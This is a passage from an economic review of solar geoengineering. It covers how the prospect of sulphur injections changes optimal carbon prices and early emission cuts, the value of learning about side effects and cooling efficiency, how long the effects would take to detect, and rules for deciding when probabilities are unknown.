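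The carbon price should fall by less than half, for three reasons. Carbon dioxide harms the oceans directly, and cooling can't prevent that. The technology may never become usable. And if it arrives in several decades, it does nothing about the harm before then. Roughly, the price falls by the fraction

$$g\,(1-c)\,p\,w,$$

where $c$ is the direct harm as a share of the price, $p$ is the chance that the technology works, and $w$ is the share of the discounted harm that occurs after deployment starts. If direct harm makes up 20% of the price, as in Heutel and colleagues' damage split, the price falls by 40% when the technology is certain to work and available now. With only a 50% chance of success, it falls by 20%. If deployment also has to wait 25 years, it falls by 12%, assuming a 2% discount rate and harm spread evenly over time.

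When the carbon price falls, emission cuts shrink by a smaller percentage. In DICE, the total cost of cuts rises with roughly the 2.8th power of their size, so the last tonnes are much more expensive to cut than the first. Halving the carbon price reduces the cuts by about a third, and lowering it by 12% reduces them by about 7%.

### Cutting emissions when the technology may fail

Emmerling and Tavoni (2017), in *Climate Engineering and Abatement*, examined the chance of failure in a model with two periods. The planner has to keep warming under a fixed limit, which requires a total reduction $N$. In the first period only emission cuts are available. Before the second, the planner learns whether solar geoengineering works. If it does, it is so cheap that it does all the remaining work, and if it doesn't, emission cuts must do it. The best early cut $A_1$ satisfies

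$$C'(A_1) = \beta\left[(1-p)\,C'(N-A_1) + p\,C_G'(N-A_1)\right].$$

Here $C'$ is the cost of one more unit of emission cuts, $C_G'$ is the cost of one more unit of cooling, and $\beta$ is the discount factor between the periods. The planner cuts emissions early until one more unit of cuts costs as much as it is expected to save later.

Emmerling and Tavoni proved that, for most plausible cost curves, early cuts fall slowly at first as $p$ rises and quickly only near certainty. They call this relationship "flat". How flat it is depends on the cost of emission cuts. If cooling is free when it works and the cost of cuts rises with the $j$th power of their depth, the solution is

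$$\frac{A_1}{N-A_1} = \left[\beta(1-p)\right]^{1/(j-1)}.$$

The table uses their discount factor, 1% a year over 50 years. The last column shows how much more the whole programme of cuts costs a planner who held the belief in the first column, if the technology then fails, than it costs a planner who never counted on the technology.

| Believed chance of success | Early cuts, cost rises with the square | Early cuts, cost rises with the 2.8th power | Extra total cost after a failure (2.8th power) |
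|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 50% | 62% | 79% | 8% |
| 80% | 29% | 55% | 38% |
| 95% | 8% | 29% | 91% |

With the squared cost, the relationship is not very flat, since a straight line would give 50% and 20% in the middle rows. The steeper cost curve matters because a planner who puts off most of the cuts may later have to make the most expensive ones.

Emmerling and Tavoni then ran WITCH, an integrated assessment model with 13 world regions and a detailed energy sector. The planner had to bring forcing down to 2.8 W/m² by 2100 so that warming would very likely stay below 2 °C. Solar geoengineering might become available in 2050. With an 80% chance that it would, the best cuts before 2050 were still about 60% of what they would be without the technology, close to the 55% in the table. With a 50% chance, emissions before 2050 were only slightly higher than without it, but the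 carbon price in 2010 fell by a third, from $28.90 to $19.40 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

The WITCH runs use assumptions chosen deliberately to favour solar geoengineering. Injections have no side effects, and a tonne of sulphur cools several times as much as it does on Niemeier and Timmreck's curve. When geoengineering works, emission cuts stop completely after 2050. Less favourable assumptions would leave more reason to cut emissions early.

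The slow decline depends partly on the fixed limit, which the planner must meet even if the technology fails. When Emmerling and Tavoni let the planner weigh climate damage against costs instead, early cuts fell almost in a straight line as the chance of success rose. A planner who can accept some extra warming after a failure has less reason to prepare for one.

An 80% chance that solar geoengineering works fully affects early emission cuts differently from a certainty that its cooling is 80% of full strength. In the WITCH model, a planner who knows the technology will work makes no early cuts even if it is extremely weak, because more sulphur can make up for the weakness. A chance of outright failure therefore does more to preserve early cuts than a low best guess of forcing efficiency does. The no-cuts result would not hold if the technology had side effects or if its cooling had a limit.

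### When high sensitivity and success go together

Solar geoengineering is most useful as insurance if it works when the climate proves sensitive. To test this, Emmerling and Tavoni assumed that climate sensitivity was equally likely to be 2.7 °C or 3.7 °C and set a warming limit of 2.5 °C. They measured emission cuts before 2050 as a share of the total cuts needed over the century if sensitivity were known and there were no solar geoengineering.

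Without the technology, early cuts were 17.1% of that total when climate sensitivity was known and 20.3% when it was uncertain. A technology with an even chance of working, whatever the sensitivity, reduced them to 16.2%. In the case most favourable to insurance, with a 90% chance of working at high sensitivity and a 10% chance at low sensitivity, they fell to 10.4%, about half of the 20.3% without the technology. With those odds reversed, they were 19.1%.

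Solar geoengineering could turn out to be either more or less useful if warming is severe. People might accept the technology more readily in that case. But Ricke and colleagues found that the cooling restores regional climates less well when climate sensitivity is high, which suggests that it would work less well when it was most needed.

Uncertainty about climate sensitivity raised early emission cuts in the WITCH model but slightly lowered them in the two-period model with squared costs. Squared costs give the planner no reason to make extra cuts as a precaution. With a steeper cost curve, cutting too little when sensitivity turns out to be high is more expensive than cutting a little too much.

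### What the models say about the carbon price

All the models imply that the price should fall, but by different amounts. In the table, prices are per tonne of carbon dioxide, and the first row for Heutel and colleagues gives the final version.

| Model | How solar geoengineering enters | Price without it | Price with it | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heutel and colleagues, 2018 article | Peak offset about a third | – | – | up to 15% |
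| Heutel and colleagues, 2015 draft | Peak offset about half | – | – | 30–45% |
| Belaia | About half of forcing offset from the start | – | – | 30% in 2030 |
| Meier and Traeger | Known values | $53 | $38 | 28% |
| Meier and Traeger | Slow uncertainty added | $53 | $40 | 25% |
| Meier and Traeger, higher climate damage | Known values | $100 | $58 | 42% |
| Meier and Traeger, higher climate damage | Slow uncertainty added | $100 | $61 | 39% |
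| Emmerling and Tavoni | 50% chance of working from 2050 | $28.90 | $19.40 | 33% |
| Helwegen and colleagues | Small yearly chance of failure, tipping possible | $11 | $5 | about 50% |
| Hartzmark and Shue | Starts at 2 °C, 0.5% yearly chance of a permanent stop | – | – | 3.4% |

Much of the disagreement about how solar geoengineering affects emission cuts today comes from how much warming the planner expects to offset, and when. Heutel and colleagues cut their estimate of this effect by at least half between the draft and the article, and the peak offset fell by a third. In Belaia's model, the carbon price in 2030 is 30% lower than under cuts alone, but emissions follow almost the same path, with a slightly higher and later peak.

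Meier and Traeger's price has a formula, which shows what remains after the cooling. It is proportional to

$$h_C + \gamma\left(f_1 + f_2 z - f_3 z^{1-n}\right) + d\,z, \qquad z = I^*/m.$$

The first term is the direct harm of carbon dioxide, mainly to the oceans, minus its benefit to plants. The second is the harm from warming that the sulphur does not offset. The third is the side effects of the extra sulphur that the planner injects in response to the extra carbon dioxide. Calculated from the published prices and parameters, about $48 of the $53 price is harm from warming and $5 is direct harm. With solar geoengineering, the harm from warming drops to about $25, but the sulphur's side effects add about $8. When climate damage is twice as high, solar geoengineering reduces the harm from warming from about $95 to $37 and its side effects add $16. The price falls by a larger fraction in this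 case because the planner injects more sulphur, while the direct harm stays small.

Uncertainty raises the carbon price by only $2 or $3 in Meier and Traeger's model, mostly because the climate's response to carbon dioxide is uncertain. Uncertain side effects add almost nothing. These figures exclude uncertainty that a first decade of injections would resolve. Emmerling and Tavoni find a much larger effect because their planner considers that geoengineering might fail outright, while Meier and Traeger's planner faces only modest shocks around a known average.

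Hartzmark and Shue get a much smaller fall because deployment begins only at about 512 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and cheap clean energy or carbon removal often arrives first. The fall is much larger if deployment starts earlier. They also assume that the direct harm of carbon dioxide adds $20 per tonne to today's price, though they note that evidence on the cost of acidification is very limited. That $20 would remain even if injections prevented all damage from warming.

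In Hartzmark and Shue's model, a vulnerable country insists on holding warming at 2 °C, and the planner who sets the carbon tax has to accept the dose of solar geoengineering that this requires. At high carbon concentrations, the price of carbon is higher with solar geoengineering than without it, because every extra tonne adds to the warming that would return if geoengineering stopped. In the one-line model, the planner could avoid this by choosing a smaller dose. The effect of solar geoengineering on optimal emission cuts therefore depends on who controls the dose as well as on how well the cooling works.

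### If emission cuts were relaxed and the technology then disappoints

Governments that relaxed their emission cuts, as these models recommend, would have to tighten them again if they learned that the injections do serious harm. In WITCH, a failure in 2050 forces emissions below the path the planner would have followed without the option of geoengineering. Meier and Traeger's base case has a 25% chance that injections stop after a decade, and if they do, the carbon price returns to $53. With higher climate damage, it jumps from about $61 to $100.

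The carbon dioxide emitted in the meantime stays in the air. In the one-line model, every loss grows with the square of greenhouse forcing, so 10% more forcing raises the loss by 21%, whether or not injections continue. The absolute increase is largest if the planner can't use injections. At the central values, the yearly loss would then rise from 3.0% to 3.6% of output, compared with a rise from 1.5% to 1.8% with the best dose.

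If the planner's probabilities were right, relaxing the cuts was still the right decision on average. The planner had already allowed for the chance of an expensive catch-up, which is why the cuts did not fall further. Over-optimism is the greater danger, because the cost of a failure rises steeply with the planner's earlier confidence, as the last column of the first table shows. Harding and colleagues also analyse the case in which over-confidence leads to too few emission cuts.

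Meier and Traeger argue for starting research and testing early. Even a rational planner cuts emissions less while expecting geoengineering to help, and early tests could correct a mistaken expectation before it does much damage. This makes sense if tests reveal the harms soon enough, but their model understates the difficulty of changing course. Power plants and factories built under a low carbon price last for decades, and Emmerling and Tavoni give the risk of locking in such fossil-fuel capital as a main reason to keep cutting emissions.

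### Does the prospect weaken real policies?

Critics of solar geoengineering fear that the prospect of a cheap remedy will become an excuse to delay emission cuts, reducing them by more than is optimal. This effect is known as moral hazard. Issues in Science and Technology's *Solar Climate Intervention* describes it as part of a general pattern in which a cheap new way to reduce a loss weakens the incentive to prevent it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) lists moral hazard among the open questions for lawmakers.

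The planner models cannot settle how solar geoengineering affects emission cuts today, because they start from a carbon price that hardly any government charges. Meier and Traeger point out that even their reduced price of $38 is far above actual carbon prices in most of the world. Most governments would have to tighten their policies to match it. Hartzmark and Shue suggest that expectations of solar geoengineering may help explain why carbon taxes are so low, but a 3.4% reduction in the optimal price can explain very little of the gap between optimal and actual prices.

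Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026), in *Climate Intervention and Mitigation*, ran an experiment in which participants played a game where everyone gains if all cooperate on emission cuts, but each has a reason to let others make the cuts. They varied how well solar geoengineering reduced climate damage and how certain its effects were. Having the technology available generally increased cooperation on emission cuts, contrary to the moral hazard worry. But cuts fell significantly as it became more effective and less uncertain.

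The increase in emission cuts makes sense because participants had different interests. Those who stood to gain most from solar geoengineering tended to cut less, while those it could harm cut more to reduce its role. Models with a single global planner leave out this response because the planner has no such motive.

The experiment is better evidence about how people respond to the incentives than about what governments will do, because its participants do not own coal mines or face elections. In Hartzmark and Shue's model, the prospect of solar geoengineering raises the present value of fossil-fuel firms by 6.5%, which would give those firms more to lose from strict climate policy and more reason to promote the technology as an alternative. Surveys can't fill this gap either, because they record opinions about strategy rather than what governments do. This is true even of *The strategic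 and governance implications of solar radiation modification* (Cherry et al., 2025), which surveyed delegates to the international climate negotiations.

Governments could also counter the effect by linking the two policies, for example by making support for research or deployment conditional on emission cuts. The link would matter most if research succeeded, because the experiment and Emmerling and Tavoni's curve suggest that geoengineering weakens emission cuts only a little when its effectiveness is doubtful, but much more when most people believe it will work.

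## The value of learning and the cost of mistaken beliefs

The value of information is how much better off a planner expects to be if they learn a quantity before acting. It is an average over everything they might learn, because nobody knows the result in advance.

### What learning is worth in the one-line model

Suppose that side-effect damage is equally likely to be zero or double the best guess, so that offsetting all the forcing costs either nothing or 6% of output. A planner who has to act without learning which is true offsets half the forcing and loses 1.5% of output on average. A planner who learns first offsets all the forcing and loses nothing if the damage is zero, or offsets a third and loses 2.0% if it is double, for an average loss of 1.0%. The information is therefore worth 0.5% of output a year, or about $675 billion at the world output that Meier and Traeger assume.

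The general rule follows from the smallest loss the planner can reach. If unchecked warming costs $A$ and offsetting everything costs $B$, the loss at the best dose is

$$L^* = \frac{AB}{A+B}.$$

The loss rises ever more slowly as $B$ grows, so the average of the losses at two values of $B$ is always below the loss at their average. The gap is the value of information. It is never negative for a single planner, who could always ignore the new information and keep the old dose.

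The table gives the value of learning three quantities, first at the central values and then with side effects a tenth as large.

| Quantity learned | Possible values | Value at the central values (share of output) | Value with a tenth of the side-effect damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-effect damage | Zero or twice the best guess, even odds | 0.50% | 0.02% |
| Climate sensitivity | 2.5 °C (80%) or 5 °C (20%) | 0.15% | 0.01% |
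| Cooling delivered | Half or one and a half times the plan, even odds | 0.005% | 0.29% |

Information has value only if it changes the dose. At the central values, a planner who learns that the injections cool 50% less than planned chooses an offset of 40%, and one who learns that they cool 50% more chooses 46%. The two doses are so close that the information has little value. If side effects are mild, the planner wants to cancel almost all the warming, so it matters a great deal whether the cooling overshoots or falls short. The most valuable thing to learn therefore depends on the best guess of side-effect damage, the least certain number in the model.

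Weak evidence is worth much less than certainty. In Moreno-Cruz and Keith's learning experiment, a test of side effects that gives the right answer three times in four is worth 0.1% of output, a fifth of the value of certainty. The value of evidence is roughly proportional to the variance it removes, and this test removes a quarter of the variance.

### Learning how well the cooling matches the warming

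Harding and colleagues estimated the value of information in a version of DICE in which the planner can cut emissions, remove carbon dioxide from the air and use solar geoengineering. The unknown quantity is the angle that measures pattern match, with their five possible values from 2° to 47°. The planner knows from the start that the true value will arrive in a certain year, and plans for it. The value of information is the difference between average discounted consumption with and without that news:

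$$\text{Value} = \sum_s p_s \sum_t \frac{C^{\text{learn}}_{s,t} - C^{\text{no learning}}_{s,t}}{(1+r)^t}.$$

Here $p_s$ is the probability of the angle $s$, $C$ is world consumption in year $t$, and $r$ is a discount rate of 3%. The sum runs from 2020 to 2200.

Learning the angle in 2020 is worth about $9.3 trillion, less than a tenth of one year's world output. The value falls roughly linearly with delay, to about $5 trillion if the angle is learned in 2120, because the planner can't undo damage that has already happened. Most of the gain comes from lower climate damage, and only a small part from cheaper emission cuts. Learning the angle still changes policy greatly. If it happens in 2050, the date of net-zero emissions can shift over a range of 200 years, and the dose changes too.

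Real research would leave some uncertainty, so Harding and colleagues also valued partial learning. Cutting the spread of beliefs by a third by 2030 is worth about $4.5 trillion, around half the value of certainty. The one-line model suggests that the share is about half, rather than a third, because narrowing the spread by a third removes five-ninths of the variance.

They compare this with a research programme costing about $2 billion. They think their estimates could be wrong by a factor of three or more, but conclude that removing even a fifth of the uncertainty would be worth about a thousand times the programme's cost. Their assumption that $2 billion would buy that much certainty is doubtful, since much of the spread in the angle reflects judgments about which hazards matter.

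Outdoor experiments would mostly improve estimates of the cooling per tonne of sulphur dioxide. Reflective's *How much would experiments involving SO2 releases reduce our uncertainty* puts the current range at 0.07–0.17 °C for each million tonnes released a year. Four recent climate models agree more closely, on 0.10–0.12 °C, but only because the models whose haze reflects more per tonne happen to cool less for a given haze. Reflective sees no physical reason for this pattern and treats the two differences as independent.

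In Reflective's small experiments, researchers would repeatedly release about 10 tonnes and track each release for up to a month. This would remove about a quarter of this uncertainty. The larger experiments would release about 25,000 tonnes over a season for several years, and could remove up to two-thirds of the uncertainty.

The quarter is a reduction in variance, which would narrow the range by only about 13%, whereas the two-thirds is a reduction in the range's width. Most of the uncertainty left after the larger experiment would be about how strongly the climate responds to a given haze, which no experiment of this size could reveal.

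Harding and colleagues also estimated that learning climate sensitivity in 2020 is worth about $18 trillion if solar geoengineering is unavailable and about $6 trillion if it is available with an angle of 15°. Learning early matters less when a planner can correct mistakes quickly. The $6 trillion figure is low partly because an angle of 15° is a good match, and a planner whose cooling turned out to be a poor match would value the knowledge more.

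### Acting on a mistaken belief

Learning narrows beliefs that are too uncertain, but beliefs can also be wrong because of enthusiasm for a new technology, lobbying by fossil-fuel producers or excessive caution. Harding and colleagues tested the effects of mistaken beliefs in two ways.

In the first test, the planner is certain of a wrong angle and never learns the true one. Believing 0° when the truth is 45° costs about $115 trillion. The over-confident planner spends less on emission cuts and carbon removal, but the extra climate damage is much larger than the savings. The opposite mistake, believing 45° when the truth is 0°, costs about $95 trillion. This planner spends too much on cutting emissions and uses too little cooling, so climate damage is still higher than necessary. If the planner is only slightly too pessimistic, the extra emission cuts reduce climate damage, but by less than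 they cost.

In the second test, the planner has a spread of beliefs, and a bias shrinks every angle in it by the same proportion. At the extreme, the planner is sure that the cooling is a perfect mirror image of the warming. The planner learns the truth in 2050, which ends the bias. The bias costs at most $1.9 trillion. A moratorium on deployment that ends with the same discovery in 2050 costs about $10 trillion, because the world is warmer in the meantime and suffers more damage later in the century.

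Harding and colleagues conclude that ruling out solar geoengineering too early can cost about as much as trusting it too much. The two large estimates, $95 trillion and $115 trillion, support this because either could be wrong by a factor of three, so the gap between them means little. The claim that a moratorium costs five times as much as over-confidence depends on several assumptions.

**The range of angles.** At the median angle of 15°, the best dose is only about three percentage points lower than for a perfect match, so an over-confident planner is nearly right in the typical case. Even at 47°, offsetting all the forcing removes 36% of climate damage. Apart from side effects, full offsetting does more harm than good only beyond 60°, and even this deliberately pessimistic distribution contains no angles that large.

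The paper fixes side-effect damage at 0.1% of output for each W/m², because varying it around that value changes policy little. Meier and Traeger's best guess is about three times as high at moderate doses. In the one-line model, where side effects are larger still, underestimating them costs more than overestimating them. A planner who believes there are none when the damage is double the best guess offsets all the warming and loses 6% of output instead of 2%, a cost of 4%. Believing the damage is double the best guess when there is none costs 1.3%.

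Complete learning in 2050 limits over-confidence to three decades in which greenhouse forcing is still moderate. Over-confidence costs $1.9 trillion with this correction and $115 trillion without it, although the larger figure also assumes that the truth is bad. If the news came late, or if governments ignored it, the cost would lie somewhere between the two.

The $10 trillion cost of a moratorium is measured against a planner who would start injections at once, which is optimal in the model. Governments that did not intend to deploy before 2050 would lose nothing by promising not to, unless warming made them want the technology in the 2030s, in which case they would lose a lot.

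The 3% discount rate also helps the optimist, because much of the harm from extra carbon dioxide comes late.

### Learning by deploying

In Harding and colleagues' model, the truth arrives in a set year whatever the planner does. Kelly and colleagues made learning depend on policy instead. Their planner doesn't know climate sensitivity or the effectiveness of the cooling, and updates both beliefs every year from the global temperature. After subtracting the known effects of greenhouse gases and the oceans, the planner is left with

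$$H = \beta T - \varphi F g + \varepsilon.$$

$T$ is this year's warming, and $\beta$ measures how strongly feedbacks sustain it, so a higher $\beta$ means a more sensitive climate. $F$ is the warming push from greenhouse gases, $g$ is the intensity of solar geoengineering, and $\varphi$ is its effectiveness. An intensity of 1 means about 5 million tonnes of sulphur a year. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is random weather, which moves the annual temperature by about 0.11 °C.

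Kelly and colleagues find that deploying solar geoengineering at realistic doses is an uninformative experiment, for two reasons. First, feedbacks push the temperature up and the injections push it down, so a moderate dose brings the total change closer to zero and the weather hides it more easily. They call this the signal strength effect. Second, the injections add another unknown. After a warm year, the planner can't tell whether the climate is more sensitive than expected, the haze is weaker than expected or the weather was unusual. This noise amplification effect slows learning about sensitivity only.

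Cooling makes climate sensitivity harder to estimate. Suppose that greenhouse gases add 3 W/m² and that sensitivity is either 2 °C or 4 °C. The eventual warming is then 1.5 °C or 3 °C, a gap of 1.5 °C. If injections offset half of the forcing, the gap shrinks to 0.75 °C while the weather stays as noisy as before. The years of data needed to tell the two values apart grow with the inverse square of the gap, so halving it makes the wait about four times as long. But the stakes also shrink, because if damage rises with the square of warming, it falls to a quarter at either sensitivity. David Keith and Peter Irvine argue in the Harvard Project on Climate Agreements' *Governance of the Deployment of Solar Geoengineering* (2018) that uncertainty about the climate grows with total forcing, so scientists might predict a partly cooled world with more confidence than a world with the same greenhouse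 gases and no cooling.

How the dose affects learning about effectiveness is less settled. In Kelly and colleagues' calibration, learning slows as the dose rises to about 37 million tonnes of sulphur a year, then speeds up. Their formula implies that a programme reveals more about effectiveness than no programme only above about 73 million tonnes a year. For sensitivity, the turning point is about 570 million tonnes.

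These thresholds depend on how sure the planner is at the start. Kelly and colleagues based the initial belief on nine volcanic eruptions between 1883 and 1991, and got 0.0675 W/m² per million tonnes of sulphur, plus or minus 8%. That range is very narrow given that climate models disagree by about 40% either way. The central value is also only about a third of what Niemeier and Timmreck's curve gives at moderate doses. Part of this difference in central values seems to come from units, because Kelly and colleagues count Pinatubo as 20 million tonnes of sulphur, while the usual estimate is about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, only half of which is sulphur.

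With a spread of 40% and everything else unchanged, the turning point for effectiveness would be about 7 million tonnes, and above 14 million a programme would lead to more learning about effectiveness than no programme. Counting the sulphur alone would halve both figures again. Seven million tonnes is within the range that Meier and Traeger recommend for 2050, so the claim that deployment slows learning about effectiveness may not hold if the starting belief is wider. The claim about climate sensitivity still holds, because its turning point remains far above any realistic dose.

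Kelly and colleagues also assume that nobody can measure the forcing directly, so the planner must infer everything from temperature. This makes learning look harder than it would be. Satellites already measure the Earth's energy imbalance, and *The enhanced capabilities of mid-infrared limb emission sounding* (Sellitto, Kosary and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a proposed satellite mission could detect and monitor very weak injections. An operator who knew how much sunlight the haze reflected would know most of what $\varphi$ represents without waiting for the temperature to respond.

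The best policy in Kelly and colleagues' model uses little solar geoengineering. The planner starts at an intensity of 0.088, or about 0.4 million tonnes of sulphur a year, mainly as a precaution against very high sensitivity. Over the next nine years, the median intensity falls as the data rule out the worst cases. It rises to 0.14 in runs where the planner comes to believe that both sensitivity and effectiveness are high, and falls to 0.01 in runs where both seem low. Kelly and colleagues describe the starting intensity as offsetting 8.8% of the forcing, but under their equation, with average effectiveness, it offsets less than 1%.

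The planner learns about climate sensitivity much faster than about effectiveness. Extreme sensitivities are ruled out within a few years, after which the estimate improves slowly. Estimates of effectiveness barely improve, because the doses are too small to reveal much about it. In the worst fifth of runs, they are still about 10% off well after 2100. Even so, a planner who expects to learn starts with more solar geoengineering than one who knows that no learning will occur.

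Low average effectiveness is much of the reason Kelly and colleagues find a peak intensity of only 0.035. When they raise the average to the value in Heutel and colleagues' journal article, the peak rises to 0.188. This is still 41% below the article's 0.32, and Kelly and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to uncertain effectiveness and slower learning.

### How long it would take to see the effects

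The time it takes to detect solar geoengineering depends on what one is looking for, and large injections would themselves be easy to detect. Smith, Alberola and colleagues (2026), in *On the detectability by uninvolved parties of covert stratospheric aerosol injection programs*, asked whether a state could secretly change its neighbours' climate. According to a summary in Solar Geoengineering Updates (2026), they conclude that others would notice any programme large enough to matter well before it affected the climate, from satellite images of the sulphur plumes and from the fleet of high-altitude aircraft. Very small experiments could stay hidden. Reflective plans to work out the smallest injection that existing instruments could detect at different places and times.

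The global cooling takes longer to detect. In a doctoral thesis that used a climate model, Lo found that statistical methods could detect the cooling from 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year within ten years, though the result depends on how natural variability is filtered out. Petchetti and Visioni cite a 2023 study by Labe and colleagues in which a classifier using only land temperatures could distinguish a world with injections from one without them after about five years. The simulated injections stopped warming at 1.5 °C while greenhouse gases kept accumulating, so the two worlds diverged quickly.

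The effects of smaller doses take much longer to detect. *Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies* (2009) estimated that clearly detecting a cooling of 0.1 °C would take 25 years, even if operators switched it on and off over a six-year cycle to make it easier to separate from slow natural changes. Tests lasting much less than a year, with far less than 0.1 million tonnes of sulphur, could show whether the particles reach the stratosphere, how they spread and how much light they reflect, but not how the climate responds. MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011) were more optimistic, arguing from climate-model runs that deployment below full scale could give meaningful tests of the climate's response within a decade.

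Petchetti and Visioni's results also suggest that a programme using less sulphur would be harder to learn from. They trained their classifier on programmes that returned warming to 1 °C, then tested whether it recognized one of the strategies at other targets. With a target of 0.5 °C, which takes more sulphur, it gave the correct strategy a probability of up to 0.70–0.91, depending on the data it used. With a target of 1.5 °C, which takes less, the figure was only 0.25–0.41.

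Regional side effects take the longest to detect. *Timescale for detecting the climate response to stratospheric aerosol geoengineering* (MacMartin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compares a world held at 1.5 °C by aerosol injections with one kept at the same temperature by lower emissions. It uses 20 simulations of a programme that injects at four latitudes and cools the planet by 1.7 °C by 2100. The difference in global rainfall exceeds natural variability after 11 years. In many places, the differences in temperature and rainfall are still smaller than natural variability at the end of the century.

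A change too small to detect over decades is usually too small to do much harm in an average year, but a planner needs to know the total harm, which could build up from many small regional changes or from rare extremes. At the central values of the one-line model, learning the side-effect damage is worth about a hundred times as much as learning the strength of the cooling, yet people would observe the cooling first. The gain from adjusting the dose in Meier and Traeger depends on the planner knowing both the damage and the strength of the cooling after a single decade.

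### When knowing more could do harm

Policymakers usually find research on environmental problems easy to support, even when they disagree about what to do. Legal Planet's *Arguments over Solar Geoengineering Research* (2021) calls solar geoengineering the one big exception. The objections concern how research changes the behaviour of people with different interests. Models with a single planner can't represent these objections, because a single planner cannot lose by learning.

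One objection to experiments is that even harmless ones are a first step towards deployment. Researchers, companies and agencies that depend on a programme would have reason to promote it, and the world might end up with injections that nobody would have chosen at the outset. Issues in Science and Technology's *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard* argues the opposite, based on empirical research, the history of experiments that fertilized the ocean with iron, and British climate policy in the 2010s.

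Harding and colleagues treat lock-in as a bias towards deployment, which costs at most $1.9 trillion in their second test. That figure understates the worry, because vested interests would keep governments from responding when they learned the truth in 2050. The first test, in which the planner never corrects the mistake, is a better guide. Suppose that research narrows the spread by a third, for a gain of $4.5 trillion, but also creates a chance of lasting over-confidence when the match is poor, at a cost of $115 trillion. A chance of about 4% would cancel the gain. Refusing to do research also carries a risk, since governments could then remain wrongly pessimistic for good, at a cost of up to $95 trillion. Nobody has measured either chance, so the calculation can't settle the issue, but it shows that the thousandfold return counts only the value of knowledge, not these risks.

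A second objection is that learning can do harm when one country controls the dose. Because the injections are cheap, the country that wants the most cooling can impose it on everyone else, which the economist Martin Weitzman called the free-driver problem. Heyen (2018) argues in *Governance of SG deployment under conditions of uncertainty* that uncertainty can then benefit society as a whole. Suppose that one country would like 1 W/m² of cooling and another 3 W/m², and that each loses the square of its distance from its ideal. The best compromise is 2 W/m², with a total loss of 2. If the second country acts alone, it chooses 3 W/m² and the total loss is 4. If doubts about side effects make it stop at 2.5 W/m², the total loss is 2.5. Correct research that removed those doubts would therefore raise the total loss from 2.5 to 4.

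Knowledge can also make agreement harder. Heyen cites Na and Shin, who found that countries cooperate less easily when they know who the likely winners and losers are. Governments that don't know whether injections would dry out their own farmland or a neighbour's have a reason to agree on compensation for whoever loses. Once forecasts are good, the likely winners have less reason to sign. In an experiment by Cherry and colleagues, participants likewise cut emissions less when the effects of solar geoengineering were more certain.

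Harding and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but expect research to remain worthwhile in a world of many governments. That is reasonable, though their model can't test it. Ignorance restrains a free driver only while that country is cautious. A government facing a disastrous heatwave might go ahead with its doubts unresolved, and would then be choosing the dose with the least information. Other countries couldn't keep it ignorant either, because any country able to deploy could also do its own research. The bargaining problem is a better reason to agree early on compensation and control of the dose, while governments are still unsure how they would fare, than to delay the research.

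## Deciding when the probabilities are not known

The best dose and the value of information are both calculated by averaging over a probability distribution, and in most of these papers the modeller chose that distribution. Meier and Traeger centred theirs on three published guesses, while Harding and colleagues and Roshan and colleagues used ranges wider than the evidence supports. Each choice is defensible, but another economist could defend a different one and get a different dose.

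More data would not always remove the need to choose. Römer, Huang and Römer (2025), in *Using CMIP6 temperature emulators for optimal climate policy under model uncertainty*, fitted simple formulas to 31 climate models and then had to decide how far to trust each one. They first weighted the models equally, then by how well each reproduced the temperatures of 1900–2014. The second method can penalize a sound model, because the climate is partly chaotic and only one of its possible histories occurred. They also concede that the true response may lie outside the range of all 31 models.

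*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which the people with a stake in a decision do not know, or do not agree on, the right model and its inputs. Economists and decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases.

### Rules for choosing without agreed probabilities

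The one-line model shows how the rules differ. Suppose sensitivity is 3 °C and the side effects of offsetting all the forcing would cost either nothing or 6% of output, which is twice the best guess. If $P$ is the probability of the 6% cost, offsetting a share $1/(1+2P)$ of the forcing minimizes expected loss.

A planner who does not know which case is more likely might give each the same probability, following the principle of insufficient reason. The best share is then 50%. This is still an expected-value calculation, and its result depends on which cases the planner includes. If the planner adds a case with damage of three times the best guess and again weights all cases equally, the best share falls to 38%.

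Another rule is to choose the dose whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst case here is the higher damage, so the planner offsets 33%, as if that damage were certain. This rule needs no probabilities, but its answer depends entirely on the most pessimistic entry on the list.

A planner can also minimize the greatest regret. Regret is the gap between the loss a planner suffers and the loss that the best dose would have brought in the same case. If $L(g,i)$ is the loss from offsetting a share $g$ in case $i$, the planner solves

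$$\min_g\,\max_i\,\left[L(g,i)-\min_{g'}L(g',i)\right].$$

Under the regret rule, the best choice is to offset 58% of the warming, more than a planner who assumed even odds would choose. Offsetting only a third would be a large mistake if the injections were harmless, and that possibility affects the choice under the regret rule but not under the worst-case rule.

Economists call aversion to unknown probabilities ambiguity aversion. Many people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from an urn with an unknown mixture, even though they have no reason to think the second urn holds fewer red ones. Suppose one expert puts the chance of the higher damage at 20% and another at 80%. An ambiguity-averse planner calculates the expected loss under each expert's probabilities and gives extra weight to the worse of the two. Rennels and colleagues note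 that experiments have found this aversion in people's choices, and that economists still disagree about whether it should guide policy.

Robust control guards against a wrong model. The planner starts from a reference belief $p$ and imagines an opponent who replaces it with a worse belief $q$, but who pays a penalty for straying from $p$:

$$\min_g\,\max_q\left\{\sum_i q_i L(g,i)-\kappa\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}\right\}, \qquad q_i\propto p_i\,e^{L(g,i)/\kappa}.$$

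The number $\kappa$ measures trust in the reference belief. When it is very large, the opponent cannot change the probabilities and the planner maximizes expected value. When it is close to zero, the opponent can change them freely and the planner follows the worst-case rule. With even odds as the reference and $\kappa$ at 1% of output, the planner offsets 41%, as if the chance of the higher damage were 73%. The formula has the same mathematical structure as Meier and Traeger's for risk aversion, but here the caution is about the probabilities themselves.

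| Rule | Best share | Loss if there are no side effects | Loss if damage is double the best guess | Best share if triple damage is also possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 50% | 0.75% | 2.25% | 38% |
| Robust control, $\kappa$ = 1% of output | 41% | 1.06% | 2.05% | 32% |
| Least bad worst case | 33% | 1.33% | 2.00% | 25% |
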